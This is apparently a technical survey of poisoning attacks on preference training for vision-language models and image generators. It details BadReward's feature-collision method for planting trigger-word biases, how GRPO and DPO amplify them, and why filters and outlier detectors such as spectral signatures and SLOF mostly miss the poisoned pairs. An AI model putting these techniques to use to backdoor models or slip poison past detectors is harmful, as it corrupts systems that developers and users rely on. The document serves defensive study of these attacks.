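Searches of research preprints up to early December 2026 found no experiment that took altered images from a web crawl, automatically generated questions, answers and preference labels for them, and trained a VLM on the resulting preference pairs. The searches did not cover news or company reports, and a developer may have run such a test privately.

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), a text-only study, suggests that much of the poison could be lost before it reaches the final model. It examines language models trained on text written by a poisoned model. Less than 0.1% of that text contained the poison, even when up to 40% of the poisoned model's own training data was poisoned. The attacker does not choose the developer's prompts, and few of them bring out the planted behaviour. Someone who posts an altered image has the same problem, because they do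 not choose the questions the pipeline uses. The paper also presents an attack designed to spread through synthetic text, so developers cannot rely on this loss as a defence.

Researchers could test this directly, without putting anything on the public web, by mixing altered photographs into a private copy of a web collection. They would run an existing pipeline on it unchanged and count how many altered photographs remain after each stage. They would then train one VLM on the resulting pairs and another on pairs from the same photographs without the alterations. If the first model made more of the mistakes the alterations were meant to cause, the counts would show which stage had failed to remove the altered photographs.

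## Poisoned preferences between generated images

The traffic-light attack in the previous section altered the picture in the question and left both answers true. With an image generator, the prompt is text and the labeller compares two pictures, so an attacker can hide the changes in the chosen picture. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) designed such an attack, BadReward, in *The Alignment Illusion*. The results below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

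Preference training has only recently become standard for image generators. In a survey by Duan and colleagues of 14 generators released since mid-2023, no developer reported using preference training before May 2025, but all five that have published a technical report since August 2025 did. Most of them used a form of DPO or of the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

The attacker picks an ordinary word as the trigger and decides what the generator should add whenever that word appears in a prompt. In one of the six goals that Duan and colleagues tested, the trigger is "fruit" and the addition is strawberries. Users type the word themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to plant a trigger later. Strawberries are harmless, but other goals were to add blood to images of traffic accidents and to make every CEO bald.

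### Feature collision

To make a poisoned pair, the attacker generates three pictures for a prompt such as "a bowl of fruit on a kitchen table". The base picture is good and contains no strawberries. The target picture shows strawberries. The inferior picture contains no strawberries and has lower quality or fits the prompt less well.

The attacker then makes small changes to the base picture until an image encoder represents it much like the target picture. This technique is called feature collision, and Shadowcast altered its photographs in much the same way. A person still sees a bowl without strawberries. The attacker submits the altered picture and the inferior one for comparison, and keeps the target picture out of the dataset. People choose the altered picture because it is the better of the two, so the label is correct.

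Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They froze a pretrained encoder and trained only the final layer to tell dogs from fish. In each of 1,099 trials, one altered picture in the training data made the classifier mislabel a chosen test picture. The attack was unusually easy here because the final layer had more weights than there were training pictures.

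Retraining every layer made the attack much harder. The early layers adjusted until they represented the altered picture correctly again, so one altered picture was no longer enough. With about 50 altered pictures and a further refinement, Shafahi and colleagues reached a success rate of up to 60%.

Reward models for image generators often resemble the easy case, since many of them add a small trainable part to a frozen encoder. But feature collision tends to fail if the attacker doesn't know which encoder the model uses, according to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the encoder, which is realistic for a reward model built on a public image-text model such as CLIP or BLIP, but much less so for one built on a private encoder.

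### How the reward model learns the bias

A reward model learns from a pair by minimising

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

where r_c and r_r are its scores for the chosen and the rejected picture. The loss falls when the chosen picture's score rises above the other's. In each poisoned pair for this goal, the prompt mentions fruit and only the chosen picture has strawberry-like features. The reward model can lower its loss by giving more credit for quality, but also by giving credit for strawberries whenever the prompt mentions fruit.

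Duan and colleagues used a public dataset of 44,900 image pairs, generated by 19 models and labeled by people. They poisoned it at a rate of 2%, or about 900 pairs if measured against the clean set. They then trained two kinds of reward model on the poisoned data, one based on CLIP and the other on ImageReward, which uses BLIP.

They then tested the CLIP-based model and ImageReward on new pairs of pictures for fruit prompts, one with strawberries and one without. Before poisoning, the CLIP-based model scored the strawberry picture higher in 55.5% of pairs, close to chance. After poisoning, it did so in every pair. ImageReward's share rose from 52.3% to 98.4%.

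The poison could also reverse an existing preference. A clean ImageReward model scored the bloodier picture of an accident higher in 8% of pairs, while a poisoned one did so in 90%. Across all six goals, both poisoned reward models scored the attacker's version higher at least 88% of the time.

### How repeated updates reinforce it

A biased reward model does no harm until someone trains a generator with it. In GRPO, the generator draws a group of pictures for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each picture i gets an advantage:

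A_i = (r_i − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

For example, a group of four fruit pictures might score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, where only the last contains strawberries. The average is 0.505 and the standard deviation 0.0087, so the strawberry picture gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If the strawberry picture had scored 0.70 instead of 0.52, the four advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so even a slight bias can have a large effect when the pictures are otherwise equally good.

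*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) cites it as a cause of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the pictures.

The effect then reinforces itself. An unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the two generators in the study, put strawberries in 6.25% of its pictures for fruit prompts. At that rate, about 23% of groups of four contain at least one strawberry picture that the reward model can favour. If training raises the rate to 30%, the share of such groups rises to 76%. The reward model stays fixed throughout, so every round pushes the generator towards more strawberries.

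A generator can also pick up accidental biases from its reward model. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with a reward model that favours attractive pictures, and the generator began to produce garish, oversaturated ones. They also tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, where one picture in each pair had a visible defect, such as a distorted object. The models' accuracy in scoring the picture without the defect higher ranged from 39% to 68%, with ties counted as half. Training a generator with two reward models at once helped only partly.

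*Pref-GRPO* proposes comparing the pictures in a group two at a time and using each picture's share of wins as its reward. This should reduce the influence of small random differences. It would probably not stop BadReward if the comparison model were poisoned, because a model that picks strawberries in every pair would give the strawberry picture the most wins.

### The direct route through DPO

DPO needs no reward model, so the attacker targets a different encoder, the frozen one that compresses each training picture. The generator learns to produce the compressed version rather than pixels. The attacker alters the base picture so that its compressed version resembles the strawberry picture's.

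A diffusion model has no simple formula for the probability of a picture, so the image version of DPO instead uses how well the generator removes noise added to the picture during training. It rewards the generator for improving more on the chosen picture than on the rejected one, relative to a fixed reference copy of the generator. When the compressed version of the chosen picture contains strawberry-like features, the generator learns to produce them for fruit prompts.

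No feedback loop strengthens a small bias here, but training can encourage the generator to draw strawberries even if it has never drawn them by chance.

### Results for the six goals

Duan and colleagues attacked two generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with both training methods. They counted a picture as a success if at least two of three VLMs found the attacker's addition in it. The table gives the success rates, where "Clean" means the unpoisoned generator.

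| Trigger and addition | SDXL: clean | SDXL: DPO | SDXL: GRPO | SD 3.5: clean | SD 3.5: DPO | SD 3.5: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 3.1% | 51.6% | 60.9% | 4.7% | 40.6% | 92.6% |
| Attractive lady, black skin | 2.3% | 87.5% | 52.4% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| CEO, bald | 4.8% | 53.9% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 92.2% | 64.8% |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9.4% | 78.9% | 85.9% | 6.3% | 96.9% | 89.8% |
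| Cat, anime style | 3.9% | 82.8% | 53.1% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Old, eyeglasses | 26.6% | 96.9% | 84.4% | 7.8% | 92.2% | 87.5% |

The attacker achieved the strawberry goal on both generators with both DPO and GRPO. After DPO, nearly every fruit picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 contained strawberries. The attacker's success rate was higher with DPO than with GRPO in eight of the twelve comparisons. On this evidence, a developer is no safer using DPO, even though it avoids the reward loop that can amplify a bias.

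A developer would probably not notice the attack in ordinary tests. Automatic scores for how appealing the pictures were and how well they fitted the prompt changed by less than 1% on 1,920 prompts from the clean dataset, and fell by 3% to 6% on prompts with the triggers.

### Why the anime cats failed

The attempt to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw every cat in anime style was the only clear failure. The reward models had learned the bias. The CLIP-based one preferred the anime cat in 91% of pairs after poisoning, up from 45%. But the image model drew anime cats only 2% of the time after GRPO training and 15.6% after DPO.

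Duan and colleagues suggest that this generator rarely produces flat anime cats. It drew none in 256 pictures before poisoning, and their examples stayed realistic even when the prompt asked for anime style. GRPO can only reinforce what the generator draws. A rate of 1% would be compatible with finding none in 256, but even then only about 4% of groups of four pictures would contain an anime cat. The text-only attack on a chatbot's reward model had the same limit.

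DPO does not depend on such chance examples, but Duan and colleagues think it too can move a generator only towards pictures within its normal range. SDXL fits this explanation, because it already drew some anime cats and both methods worked on it. However, Stable Diffusion 3.5 could learn the style, since an attack on supervised training raised its rate to 63%. At least part of the problem therefore seems to lie in how preference training changes the generator.

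### What people noticed

The attack works only if people prefer the altered picture and don't report it as suspicious. Duan and colleagues tested this in a blind study of 120 poisoned pairs, 20 for each goal, with three annotators judging each pair. The annotators preferred the altered picture to the inferior one in 91.67% of pairs. In a separate check, they flagged 0.83% of altered pictures, or one in 120, as anomalous.

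Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small. With 110 successes in 120 pairs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the preference rate is about 85% to 95%, which does not account for differences between annotators. Individual annotators preferred the altered picture in 78% to 89% of pairs and flagged between 0.83% and 7.5% of the altered pictures. A large annotation team with a few attentive members might therefore catch more than would be expected from the headline figure.

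The annotators also judged pairs in which the picture the attacker wanted them to prefer openly showed the addition, such as visible strawberries. They flagged none of these pairs and had little reason to find them suspicious, since strawberries are a reasonable response to a request for fruit. But they preferred the intended picture in only 71% of pairs, so the hidden changes helped mainly by getting the pairs the label the attacker wanted.

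It is less clear who could carry out the attack. Crowdworkers normally choose between pictures supplied to them, but BadReward's attacker must submit the prompt and both pictures. Duan and colleagues say they assume the attacker has access to the annotation process. The publisher of a preference dataset would already control the prompts and pictures.

### Compared with poisoning supervised training

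An attacker could instead poison the earlier stage, in which a generator learns from single captioned pictures. Duan and colleagues compared BadReward with two such attacks. The first, Nightshade by Shan and colleagues, makes a generator draw the wrong subject. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) introduced the second, B², in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*.

B² resembles BadReward in its effect on a generator. Its triggers are pairs of ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing", and its training pictures openly show the feature the attacker wants added, such as a bald president in a red tie. Each caption omits that feature but is otherwise accurate, so the picture and caption are similar enough to pass a CLIP similarity check. Naseh and colleagues used 400 poisoned pictures per attack and put the cost at $12 to $18.

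BadReward had a higher success rate than both older attacks in 7 of 12 settings and tied in one. For strawberries, it reached 96.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, against 95.4% for B², and 85.9% on SDXL, against 92.2%. But the count of seven uses whichever of DPO and GRPO gave BadReward the higher success rate in each setting, and the developer chooses the training method, not the attacker. With DPO alone, BadReward beat both older attacks in five settings and tied in one, while with GRPO alone it beat them in three. Preference training is therefore about as vulnerable as supervised training.

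The older attacks also took effect sooner. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, supervised poisoning raised the rate for every goal by the time the generator had seen a sixth of the poisoned samples. With GRPO, the rate climbed gradually as the small advantages added up.

Poisoning the later stage also helps the attacker because less training follows it. Duan and colleagues used supervised training to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker, then continued with clean preference training on joker prompts, which steadily weakened the planted behaviour. Clean preference training can thus repair some earlier damage, but an attacker who poisons the preference data prevents this repair.

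### Filtering the finished pictures

Many services check pictures before showing them to users. Duan and colleagues ran two common filters on 256 pictures for each goal, drawn equally from both generators and both training methods. One was Stable Diffusion's own safety filter. It lists 20 unsafe concepts, including nudity, according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The other was Q16, which classifies pictures as morally positive or negative.

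Only Q16 helped much, and only against blood. Of the 256 accident pictures, 159 contained blood. The results were as follows:

| Filter | Bloody pictures blocked | Bloody pictures left | Share of all 256 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 159 | 62.1% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 8 | 151 | 59.0% |
| Q16 | 149 | 10 | 3.9% |

Q16 achieved this by being very strict. It also blocked 43 of the 97 accident pictures without blood, so users would have received only 64 pictures, a quarter of the total. Ten of those still contained blood.

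For the other five goals, neither filter lowered the attacker's success rate by more than 2.73 percentage points. A single picture of strawberries or of a man with glasses is harmless. The problem is how often the generator adds strawberries or glasses, which a filter that examines one picture at a time cannot measure.

A developer could look for the pattern by generating many pictures for common words before and after preference training and comparing what appears in them. A rise in strawberries from 6% to 97% would be obvious to a developer who counted them, but it is hard to know which words to try and what to count. Naseh and colleagues used two-word triggers because testing either word alone reveals much less.

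### What remains unknown about AI labellers

People labelled the clean data in these experiments and judged the poisoned pairs in the blind study. Duan and colleagues say they did not test whether an AI labeller would prefer the altered pictures. Their results therefore show how correctly labelled poisoned pairs affect a generator, but not how many such pairs an automatic pipeline would produce.

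Whether a VLM labeller would choose the altered picture probably depends on its own encoder. If the hidden changes don't affect that encoder, the VLM would choose the altered picture of fruit for the same reason a person would, because it looks better than the other one. If the encoder resembles the one under attack, the VLM may detect strawberries, which would hardly count against a picture of fruit. But the clean ImageReward model's low scores for blood suggest that a labeller that detected blood in the altered accident picture might reject it. The pair would then teach the generator to avoid blood.

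Researchers could settle much of this without training a generator by showing BadReward's pairs to several AI labellers and counting how often each chose the altered picture.

The attacker also has to get an image into the pair. In *DeDPO* (2026), a VLM or the generator itself supplies missing labels for pairs of generated images. If the developer's own generator produced both images, an outsider could not replace either one. The risk is greater when a developer imports images from elsewhere and adds labels automatically.

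Some pipelines don't use a labeller. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) compares two ways of making preference pairs. The first ranks generated pictures by reward score. The second uses a real photograph as the chosen picture and a copy with damaged anatomy as the rejected one. In the second method, a poisoned photograph from the web would automatically become the chosen picture. However, the damage affects only part of the picture, so the rejected copy would probably keep most of the hidden changes. If both pictures had the same strawberry-like features, the generator would learn little about strawberries from the pair.

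Current reward models may differ from those in the experiments in other ways too. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes VLMs fine-tuned to score pictures for Alibaba's image generator. The team trained most of them on scores that people gave to single pictures, because this led to better results than training on pairs. People could still give an altered picture a high score, but no inferior picture would appear beside it to make the strawberry-like features stand out. If fine-tuning also changed the VLM's image encoder, an attacker with only the public version could not be sure that the collision still worked.

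## Detecting poisoned samples by their features

A person who checks a clean-label pair sees an ordinary picture and a correct label. For the attack to work, the model must pick up something that the person misses. Many detection methods look for this signal in embeddings. They compute an embedding for every training sample, flag the samples that lie apart from the rest, and discard them before training the final model.

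Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers and contrastive models, where some work very well. The filters tested so far caught only a small share of the poisoned samples in the two published attacks that use altered images to poison preference pairs.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied backdoors in image classifiers. In one of their examples, the attacker changes a single pixel in photographs of planes, labels them "bird" and mixes them with photographs of real birds. The classifier learns to associate the pixel with the label "bird". Because the pixel alone predicts the label, training amplifies its effect on the embeddings, and the embeddings of the altered planes end up some distance from those of the real birds.

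The detection method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the training images with one label, such as "bird", and compute the embedding e_i of each image from one of the classifier's later layers.
3. Centre the embeddings by subtracting their average, ē, from each one.
4. Put the centred embeddings into a matrix, one per row, and find its top singular vector, v. This is the direction along which the embeddings vary most, written as a vector of length 1.
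5. Give each image the score ((e_i − ē) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. A developer who expects at most n poisoned images removes 1.5n.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new classifier from scratch on the remaining images.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, which is 5% or 10% of that class but only 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. Before filtering, the classifier gave the attacker's label to between 74% and almost 100% of test images with the trigger.

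In 20 of 36 tests, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst test, it left 57 of 250. The retrained classifier gave the attacker's label to images with the trigger at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a classifier trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

The filter also removes many clean images, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If the developer expects 250 poisoned images, the filter removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total.

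The method worked because the poisoned samples had become the main source of variation in their class. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned cars to the cat class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The method failed on raw pixels, so it needs a model that has already learned the backdoor.

Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, again one label at a time.

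### Why dilution matters

Spectral signatures find the poison only if it causes more variation than anything else in the group. Suppose, in an invented example, that each embedding of a bird picture has just two numbers. The first describes the background and has a variance of 1, in clean and poisoned pictures alike. The second is 0 for every clean picture and Δ for every poisoned one. If poisoned pictures make up a share ε of the group, the variance of the second number is

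ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The top singular vector follows whichever number varies more. It therefore points towards the poison only if this variance exceeds 1, which means that

Δ > 1 / √(ε(1 − ε))

With Δ = 4 and 10% poison, the variance of the second number is 0.1 × 0.9 × 16 = 1.44, so the vector points along that number. Its average is 0.4, so each poisoned picture scores (4 − 0.4)² = 12.96 and each clean one scores 0.16, and the filter removes all the poisoned pictures. With 2% poison, the variance is only 0.31. The vector then points along the background, so the filter removes birds in unusual places and catches poisoned pictures only by chance.

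The table gives the smallest shift that the method could detect in this example, in standard deviations of the background.

| Poison as a share of the group | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 2% | 7.1 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 |
| 0.01% | 100 |

This is why the method works through one class at a time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 250 poisoned images made up 4.8% of the enlarged class, so the formula gives a minimum shift of 4.7. In a search of the whole dataset, they would have made up only 0.5% of the images, and the minimum would have been 14.2. The true minimum would probably be higher still, because images vary more across classes than within one.

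Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and clean pictures vary in all of them. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate clean from poisoned samples if the squared shift is at least 6/ε times the largest variance within either group, where ε is the poisoned fraction. That is a shift of 7.7 standard deviations at 10% poison and 17.3 at 2%. The method can succeed with smaller shifts, but the proof shows that rarer poison is harder to find.

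A question with two free-text answers has no class label such as "bird", so preference data often can't be divided into classes where poisoned samples would make up a larger share. A developer could instead search the whole dataset, where that share is lowest, or group the pairs by subject.

Grouping by subject could help against an attack on a single subject, such as traffic lights, but it could also create groups with more poisoned pairs than clean ones. The clean data in *DPOison-VL* consisted of general descriptions and yes-or-no questions about objects, so the roughly 246 poisoned pairs about traffic lights might well outnumber the clean pairs on that subject. The group's average would then lie closer to the poisoned pairs, and the filter would start to remove clean pairs instead.

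### Spectral signatures and correct labels

Tran and colleagues tested their filter only on poisoned samples with the wrong label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of the filter on correctly labelled poisoned pictures that do not visibly contain the trigger. For each pair of classes tested, the filter flagged 135 pictures from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. It found no poisoned pictures for most pairs and almost half of them in the best case, while a random choice of 135 would have included about 17. The researchers had even specified which class to search. They attribute the failure to the poisoned pictures' embeddings, which largely overlapped with those of clean pictures.

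A later comparison, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), is more favourable. It tested several detection methods against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the retrained classifier's accuracy on test pictures with the trigger, so higher numbers mean a better defence. Classifiers trained on the unfiltered data scored about 86% to 87% on pictures without the trigger. The last column is the paper's own method, explained at the end of this section.

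| Labels of the poisoned pictures | Poison rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, first set-up | 1.5% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
| Wrong, first set-up | 5% | 13% | 14% | 83% |
| Wrong, second set-up | 1.5% | 50% | 78% | 84% |
| Wrong, second set-up | 5% | 11% | 13% | 84% |
| Correct, pictures also altered | 1.5% | 76% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct, pictures also altered | 5% | 42% | 86% | 85% |
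| Correct, trigger only | 5% | 72% | 83% | 84% |
| Correct, trigger only | 10% | 52% | 72% | 85% |

Spectral signatures helped against all four attacks with correct labels but failed against three of the four with wrong labels, so a correct label alone doesn't defeat the method. It may have worked despite the correct labels because every poisoned picture in this comparison carried the trigger, which gave the pictures a distinctive feature in common. The hidden-trigger pictures lacked such a feature, as do the altered pictures in the preference attacks.

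### Local-density detection

When poison is too rare for spectral signatures to work, its rarity can make it easier to find by measuring how far each embedding is from its neighbours. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) did this with CLIP models trained on poisoned web data. Pictures with the same trigger had similar embeddings, far from those of clean pictures. A poisoned picture in a small random batch therefore has few others like it nearby. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains about 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are nearly always clean and far away.

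The method first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data. It then draws random batches and measures the distance d_k from each picture's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, counting captions as well as pictures. Huang and colleagues mostly used k = 16. The simplest score, called k-distance, is d_k itself. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares a picture q with its neighbours:

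SLOF(q) = the average of d_k(q) / d_k(o) over the k nearest neighbours o

If a poisoned picture has a d_k of 0.9 and each of its 16 neighbours has a d_k of 0.6, its SLOF score is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A clean picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1. Dividing by the neighbours' distances helps keep clean pictures of uncommon subjects from scoring high, because their neighbours are also widely spaced. A third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), refines SLOF by accounting for the number of directions in which embeddings vary around each neighbour.

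### Results on web data

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC3M) that they could still download. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than chance. SLOF's AUC ranged from 97.1% to almost 100% with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and from 71% to 99% with a vision transformer. They therefore suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 model, whatever model the developer wants to train afterwards.

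Even a detector with a high AUC can throw away many clean pairs. The table gives SLOF's results with the ResNet-50 encoder for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Poison rate | AUC | Clean pairs flagged when the filter catches 95% of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target picture, false captions | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.06% |
| Patch, false captions | 0.01% | 99.86% | 0.25% |
| Three triggers, different targets | 0.1% | 98.74% | 4.4% |
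| Patch, true captions | 0.07% | 97.10% | 11.2% |

For the patch with false captions, catching 95% of about 230 poisoned pairs would mean discarding about 5,800 clean pairs. For the patch with true captions, it would mean discarding about 258,000 clean pairs to catch 95% of about 1,600 poisoned ones. Correct labels made the poison much harder to isolate here too. On a larger dataset, CC12M, the AUC for the patch with true captions fell to 90%.

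Such losses usually matter little in a web dataset. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new models on the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell to zero, from 100% with false captions and 95% with true ones. Two attacks still worked some of the time, one with a photo filter as its trigger (10%) and one with three triggers and different targets (15%). Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one percentage point. Adding a second training objective, so that the models also learned from similar samples, cut every attack's success rate to 0.3% or less.

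The filter also stopped the attack on one target picture, though that attack succeeded against both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP in the same study. Scoring all the pairs took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. But the developer has to train CLIP twice, once to find the poisoned pairs and once on the cleaned data.

Local-density detection needs the poison to be fairly rare, unlike spectral signatures, which need it to be concentrated. SLOF's AUC for the patch attack was 99.9% at a poison rate of 5% but fell to 63% at 10%, when poisoned images had many poisoned neighbours. Increasing k, the number of neighbours considered, from 16 to 256 brought it back to almost 100%. Huang and colleagues consider such high poison rates unrealistic for web-scale datasets because of the cost to the attacker. They are more plausible in a small preference set, where 10% may be only a few hundred pairs.

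### The birthday-cake backdoor

Huang and colleagues also ran the filter on CC3M without adding any poison, then looked through the pictures with the highest scores. Many were placeholders from websites that had taken down the original image. The captions still described the missing pictures, so a model could learn nothing useful from these pairs. This helps explain why discarding a tenth of the data did so little harm.

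Another group had 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the dataset, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The researchers suspected that these pictures had accidentally created a backdoor. To test this, they searched for a pattern that made a CLIP model match other pictures with the cake caption. When they added the pattern to ImageNet test pictures, their own model matched them with the cake caption 92% of the time. For a public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M, the rate was 99% with a pattern recovered from that model.

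Such a search might find an effective pattern for any caption, whether or not the model has a backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran it twice for "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time. This supports their explanation, but the comparison isn't exact because they started the cake search from a picture of a cake and the shark searches from random values. They also tried only one subject besides cake.

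There is no sign that anyone planted the cake pictures. Stock-image sites often publish many near-identical pictures with the same caption, which would have the same effect as an attacker repeating one. The danger to a developer who reuses the public model is similar either way, because anyone who discovers the pattern can exploit it.

### Filters on DPOison-VL

The same three local-density scores did very badly on the altered images in *DPOison-VL*. The researchers mixed poisoned images from the red-car and traffic-light attacks with clean training images, then computed embeddings with two ready-made CLIP models. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each filter caught with the larger model, averaged over the two attacks.

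| Filter | Poison caught by removing 5% of the data | Poison caught by removing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal (expected) | 5.00% | 10.00% |
| SLOF | 4.88% | 12.93% |
| DAO | 0.33% | 0.98% |
| k-distance | 0.00% | 0.33% |

SLOF was the best filter, but it was hardly better than chance. A 5% attack poisons 614 images. SLOF would catch about 30 of them by removing 5% of the data and 79 by removing 10%. Removing the same amounts at random would catch about 31 and 61. With the smaller CLIP model, SLOF did worse than random removal at both settings.

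The results for k-distance and DAO are far below chance, so the poisoned images must have had unusually close neighbours. This is probably because each attack used pictures of a single subject, and the red-car attack used several altered copies of the same photographs. A developer might therefore learn more by looking for crowded groups than for isolated images. That would also flag many clean groups, such as ordinary street scenes, so someone would still have to decide which groups were suspicious.

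This was a harder test than the one on web data. Huang and colleagues used a model that had trained on the poison and learned to recognise its trigger. The CLIP models in the *DPOison-VL* test had never trained on the poisoned pairs, so training had not strengthened the hidden changes in their embeddings. The attacker had tuned those changes to a different model, Qwen3-VL-2B, and the images shared no trigger. The filters examined only the images, although the attack also depends on the questions and answers.

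A fairer test would be to train the VLM on the suspect pairs first and then apply the filters to its own embeddings. Preference training is short compared with training CLIP from scratch, so a developer could feasibly do it twice. The filters might still perform poorly, because similar ones missed most of the poison that Pathmanathan and colleagues added to text-only DPO data, even though the poisoned pairs shared a visible trigger.

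### Detectors tested on BadReward

Duan and colleagues tested six detectors on BadReward's pairs of generated images. Four of them used image embeddings. Two examined the embedding of the chosen image, and two examined the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected images. In each case, one detector found outliers by Mahalanobis distance and the other used an isolation forest. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sample lies from the average, adjusted for how much the clean data varies in that direction. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats samples that soon end up alone as outliers.

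The other two detectors used a reward model trained only on clean pairs. The chosen picture contained hidden features that weren't in the prompt, so this model might give it a suspiciously low score, or score it only slightly higher than the rejected picture.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs it wrongly flags. Duan and colleagues set each detector's threshold on held-out clean pairs, then measured how much poison the detector caught.

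| Detector | AUC | Poison caught at 1% false positives | Poison caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen picture, Mahalanobis distance | 80.8% | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Chosen picture, isolation forest | 41.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between pictures, Mahalanobis distance | 52.9% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between pictures, isolation forest | 38.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward score for the chosen picture | 65.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
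| Small gap between the two reward scores | 67.0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The best detector has an AUC of 80.8%, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it removes only 6.4% of poisoned pairs. If a developer applied it to 100,000 pairs, of which 2,000 were poisoned, it would remove 128 poisoned pairs and 980 clean ones. The remaining 98,892 pairs would include 1,872 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share would fall only from 2% to 1.89%.

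At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector removes 476 poisoned pairs and 4,900 clean ones, leaving 1.61% of the remaining pairs poisoned. That is probably still enough for the attack to work. Duan and colleagues varied the poison rate in a simpler version of the attack, where the attacker also controlled the labels, and found the widest gap in reward between pictures with and without strawberries at 1.5%.

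Having people check the flagged pairs would not help much either. At the 1% setting, about one in nine flagged pairs is poisoned. In nearly all of the poisoned pairs, reviewers would see a good picture next to a worse one, with the correct label.

The result for Mahalanobis distance, the best detector, may be too optimistic because the poisoned pictures came from the image generator Flux.1 and the clean pictures came from 18 other generators. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have partly picked up the difference in generators instead of the hidden changes. The reward detectors require a reward model that the attacker hasn't poisoned, and a developer with enough trustworthy pairs to train one has less need for the suspect data.

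Duan and colleagues did not test spectral signatures because, in their view, the method assumes that the poison is mislabelled, whereas BadReward's labels are correct. The original method does make this assumption, and the hidden-trigger results support their decision. But spectral signatures helped against all four attacks with correct labels in the tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, so they would have been worth trying. The experiments in *DPOison-VL* did not include spectral signatures either.

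As a substitute for classes, a developer could also group image-preference pairs by the words in their prompts, because each BadReward attack uses an ordinary word as its trigger. If 900 poisoned pairs and 3,600 clean ones shared the word "fruit", poison would make up 20% of that group. The smallest detectable shift in the invented example would then be 2.5, compared with 7.1 when the same poison makes up 2% of the whole dataset.

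The developer would not know which word to check, but could run the calculation for every common word. Removing the highest-scoring pairs from each group would discard a lot of clean data, so it would be better to look first for groups with an unusually large top singular value. This might still fail if the hidden changes barely shift the embeddings of the model the developer uses.

### Backdoors and ordinary features

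Khaddaj and colleagues argue that there can be no general method for detecting backdoors. Treating poisoned samples as outliers assumes that clean data has a known structure and that poisoned samples differ from it. Nobody has a precise description of how natural images are distributed, and clean datasets contain many unusual features that affect a model's predictions just as a trigger does.

They demonstrate this with two examples. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the modified dataset tended to label other animals and objects as cats when they had hats on. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

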